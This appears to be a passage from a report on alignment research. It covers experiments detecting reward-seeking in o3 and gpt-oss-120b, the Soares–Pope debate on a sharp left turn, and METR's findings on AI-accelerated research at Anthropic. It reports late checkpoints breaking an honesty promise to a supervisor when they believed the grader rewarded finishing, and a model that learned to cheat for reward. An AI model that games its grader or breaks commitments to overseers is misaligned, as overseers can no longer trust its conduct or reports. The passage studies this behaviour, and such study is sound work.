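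The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, office memos and academic papers. Telling the model directly what the grader prefers does not work well, because the model may recognise a test. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another; in the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party preferred, so that the model could not imitate an AI following the grader. If the first copy uses its grader's preferred style 80% of the time and the second copy uses that same style 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

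The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. An earlier design had failed this check because it described only one party's preferences at a time, and the models assumed the other parties would agree.

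The researchers then compared early and late checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task. In the other version, the preferences were swapped.

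| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column divides the odds of breaking the promise in one condition by the odds in the other. By this measure, the late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Reading that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, although the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

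The coding-style tests gave a broader but less dramatic result. On average over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

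Comparisons with evolution cannot provide this kind of evidence, because nobody can give two otherwise identical humans opposite beliefs about what natural selection favours, or test our ancestors at successive stages of their evolution. The experiment also answers part of the complaint about hidden goals, because it separates two motives that look the same in ordinary behaviour.

The results support the weak conclusion but count somewhat against the claim that trained goals are practically impossible to predict, since researchers were describing reward-seeking as a likely result of training by 2022. An unintended goal can be predictable and still be dangerous. For example, a model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to approve may behave differently when no grader is present.

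It is not yet clear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model seek reward, at least not to a degree that this method detects. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why only one of them showed the effect.

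### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses that question with a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on a range of models and training methods. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

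A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick for scoring well. A general strategy, working out what the grader rewards, scores as well as the trick in every environment but starts out a thousand times rarer than any of the tricks. Each training step makes whatever works in that environment more common by the same factor. Over the whole run, a strategy that works at every step becomes about 3,000 times more common relative to strategies that never work.

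With only one environment, the trick that works there benefits from every step, just as the general strategy does, so the general strategy remains a thousand times rarer than the trick. If the same number of steps is spread over ten environments, each trick benefits from only a tenth of them and becomes 2.2 times as common as it was at the start. The general strategy still benefits from every step and becomes 3,000 times as common, so it ends up about 1.3 times as common as each trick.

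*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with another toy model. Even when reward-seeking starts out very unlikely, enough variety in training can make it dominant. The variety required roughly follows a power law, which is a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

This limits how much developers gain by choosing their data. Moving the coin around exposes an agent that only runs to the right, but an agent that works out what each grader rewards will do well wherever the coin is. To catch that agent, developers would need cases where it is wrong about what the grader rewards, like those the invented documents created. Even then, further training might only correct the agent's beliefs about the grader and leave it seeking reward.

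## Whether human evolution predicts sudden jumps in AI ability

Developers are more likely to catch an unintended goal if a system's abilities grow slowly enough for them to test it along the way. Human abilities grew quickly by evolutionary standards, and some AI researchers expect AI abilities to do the same.

### Soares's argument from human history

People landed on the Moon even though evolution never selected for skill at rocket engineering. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some AI system will similarly start to work well in fields far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without separate training for its most impressive feats. He also predicts that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will break down at the same time. He calls this combination a sharp left turn.

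Soares expects abilities to spread further than good behaviour because very different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking. Training on many tasks therefore pushes a system towards general competence. But accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so nothing comparable pushes the system towards the goal its developers wanted.

Soares's main precedent is our own species. Natural selection acted continuously, but what animals could do increased sharply when humans arrived. With machines, we fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far more. People managed this without being able to redesign their own brains, so Soares doesn't think an AI would need to rewrite itself either. Human learning improved abilities faster than the genetic change that had produced it, and any learning inside a trained AI might likewise improve abilities faster than gradient descent does.

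### Pope's explanation of the human jump

In April 2023 Pope replied that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. His argument has four steps:

1. Selection changes the genome only slightly in each generation, and what animals learn dies with them.
2. The brains of our ancestors improved steadily, but this made little difference while every generation had to start again.
3. Culture then let people pass on part of what they had learned. Learning was already much faster than selection, so ability shot up once its results could accumulate.
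4. AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate.

Developers usually do start a new model from random weights and discard the old ones, which could be an objection to the last step. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much computation as the newest. Reusing all of that work would bring a modest gain, much smaller than the one he attributes to culture.

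### How much faster culture is than genes

Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The estimate starts from his figure of two brain updates per second, or about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, and adds three assumptions:

- Selection makes one update per generation.
- An update to a brain is worth as much as an update to the genome.
- Culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what a person learns.

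Dividing 1.26 billion by 10,000 gives 126,000. If culture preserves only a millionth, the result falls to 1,260, and the two processes would be equally fast if it preserved about a billionth. So culture would still be faster if the last assumption were wrong by a large factor, but the figure of 100,000 would no longer be accurate.

The assumption that the two kinds of update are worth the same is harder to defend. Pope thinks it is conservative, but many updates to a brain record things like where someone left a cup, while one step of selection draws on the lives of a whole population. Counting bits gives a rough check. Earlier in this report, estimates of selection's speed ranged from about one bit per generation to at most 600. A book of 100,000 words holds perhaps 600,000 bits once compressed. If each generation passed on one more such book, culture would be between 1,000 and 600,000 times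 faster than selection. This count is generous because much of a book is wording and not useful knowledge, but most human generations in recent centuries have added far more than one book.

### Culture as a third process

Culture changes what there is to learn, but not the genome or, directly, the rules by which a brain learns. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) describes three ingredients that culture shares with natural selection: new variants appear, some of them survive a test, and later variants build on the survivors. In science, the variants are ideas, and people judge them by experiment or by whether they make sense given existing knowledge.

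The speed of recent human success is good evidence that culture caused it. The first powered flight and the first crewed Moon landing were 66 years apart, about three generations. Natural selection can't have produced aerospace engineering in that time, since even a strongly favoured gene variant takes dozens of generations to become common.

It is less clear what started the process. Critics of Pope's account point out that animals could pass on some learning long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and in parts of a monkey's cortex about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. If passing on learning was so valuable, and monkeys already had some of the abilities it requires, it is odd that animals went so long without doing much more of it. Fire, language or trade may have mattered as much as any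 increase in how much people could pass on.

Another possibility is that culture had to cross a threshold. Suppose each person who knows a technique teaches it to R others on average. After 20 generations, the number of people who know it falls to 12% of its starting level if R is 0.9, but grows almost sevenfold if R is 1.1. A small improvement in teaching or memory could therefore turn a species that keeps losing its inventions into one that accumulates them. This explanation is less reassuring about AI than Pope's, because a gradual improvement can produce an abrupt change even if large amounts of learning weren't being wasted beforehand.

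Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks his account leaves out two of the three ingredients. Pope emphasises how much knowledge people pass on, and language models already absorb enormous amounts of it. But human mathematicians can also shut themselves in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. They do this by judging which ideas hold together and building on them. In early 2025 Byrnes thought public models could make little lasting progress this way, and he expected a large change when they could.

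### Whether the human case counts as evidence

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that human history should make us more worried about AI, because we would surely be less worried if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness.

In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope answers that such a history was almost impossible. He argues that once learners suddenly become able to accumulate what they learn, a jump follows whether or not learning systems generally tend to jump.

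To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose we start out 20% confident that such a general tendency exists. If the human jump was 20 times more likely with the tendency than without it, our confidence should rise to 83%. If it was twice as likely, our confidence should rise to 33%. If it was equally likely either way, as Pope thinks, our confidence should stay at 20%. It is hard to be as sure as Pope that the jump was inevitable, given the doubts about how culture began, but his explanation is plausible enough to rule out a ratio near 20.

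### Pope's conditions and current systems

According to Pope, for AI ability to jump for the same reasons human ability did, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks doing this would be extremely foolish.

Mowshowitz finds these conditions too strict. In his view, it makes no difference whether a developer creates the inner learner on purpose. The learner also needs only enough of an advantage to outpace whatever is meant to correct it, not an advantage of billions. And supervision can exist but fail. Reproductive fitness restrains culture, for example by limiting the size of celibate religious movements, but this restraint weakens as culture changes faster relative to human lifetimes.

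Pope replies that he was listing the conditions for a jump with the human cause, and not for every way that AI could go wrong. Read that way, the list is a fair test of the analogy, and current systems meet it only in part:

| Condition | People under natural selection | A model in reinforcement learning | A released agent that keeps notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inner objective omits what the outer process favours | Yes, innate rewards don't refer to fitness | Partly, since developers choose the rewards but can choose badly | Partly, for the same reason |
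| About a billion inner steps per outer correction | Yes | No, usually hundreds of thousands at most | Possibly, over several months |
| No supervision of the inner learner | Yes | No | Depends on the developer and user |

The middle column reflects an exchange among commenters. One suggested that very long chains of reasoning nearly meet Pope's conditions, because a model takes many steps before training corrects it. Another replied that training can act on the reasoning itself, whereas selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also starts each attempt with everything it learned from human text. Pope's human generation is still about 12,000 times longer than an attempt of 100,000 steps.

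An agent with lasting memory comes closer. If a single copy produced 50 tokens per second without a break for the six months between two versions of a model, it would take about 790 million steps without any update to its weights, not far below Pope's 1.26 billion. If each session starts afresh, almost all of what the agent worked out is lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Pope's claim that AI has no such loss to remove is therefore right about training but not about use. Notes, shared files and continual learning could remove this loss, but developers can introduce them gradually and watch the effects, which natural selection could not do with culture.

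### Faster progress at Anthropic

Pope accepts that AI might progress rapidly if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new data to train on. Mowshowitz sees both as close parallels to human culture, since people also work out how to teach one another and prepare material for their children to learn from. Pope thinks culture moderately resembles seeking out new data but has little in common with AI contributing to AI research, because humans have never been able to redesign the brains they learn with.

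There is now direct evidence about the first. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

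The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the explanation for the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

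A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each normally supplies half, and growth in computing power hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2.

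Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace without more computers takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so her final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, although people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

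Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". People still choose much of the direction of this research and remain part of the outer loop.

The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers, where Pope would expect the fastest progress. In his comment on Mowshowitz's reply, he describes a model that generates many attempts, keeps those that a checker scores highly, trains on them and repeats the process. This can continue for a long time in chess or mathematics, because the rules or a proof checker reliably identify success. For a military strategy or a scientific theory, the scores eventually stop tracking quality. Nobody has measured progress on such problems as well, so METR's result doesn't show that it is slower. *AI R&D-relevant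 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the measurable abilities are becoming harder to track.

### Acceleration and a jump inside one training run

METR measured the rate of improvement from one model to the next, whereas Soares describes a system whose abilities suddenly spread far beyond its training, perhaps between two saved copies from the same run. Even at double speed, when a three-month training run would coincide with six months of progress at the old rate, developers would still get a series of models to test, each moderately better than the last.

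A sudden jump and a steady acceleration can look alike from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up with the release of Mythos and no other change in pace. That reading is hard to defend once the company's unreleased models are included, because the points then look more like a steady acceleration. A jump between public releases can therefore be partly due to models the company hasn't released.

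Acceleration could also become abrupt if it compounds. Suppose the first year's worth of progress at the old rate takes six months, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and the fourth takes three weeks. If testing a model properly takes a month, developers fall behind at the fourth step. They would then face much the same problem as with a jump within one training run, but the cause would be AI research rather than a learner that had escaped its training.

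It is unclear whether the speedup will compound. Cotra's reasoning implies that AI has to help more and more just to maintain the doubled pace, because the remaining ideas get harder to find. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though this is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Byrnes expected systems that can keep building on their own discoveries to arrive more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years, but doubted that people would use the time well.

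None of this evidence tests the other half of the sharp left turn, the claim that good behaviour fails as abilities grow. METR measured only abilities. Pope compared eight methods for shaping or checking models' behaviour with eleven advances in ability, and expected no pair to conflict badly. Mowshowitz objects that this comparison covers only systems of similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones. Pope recommends choosing a method and an advance at random and testing whether the advance makes the method less effective. Developers can repeat that test with every new model.
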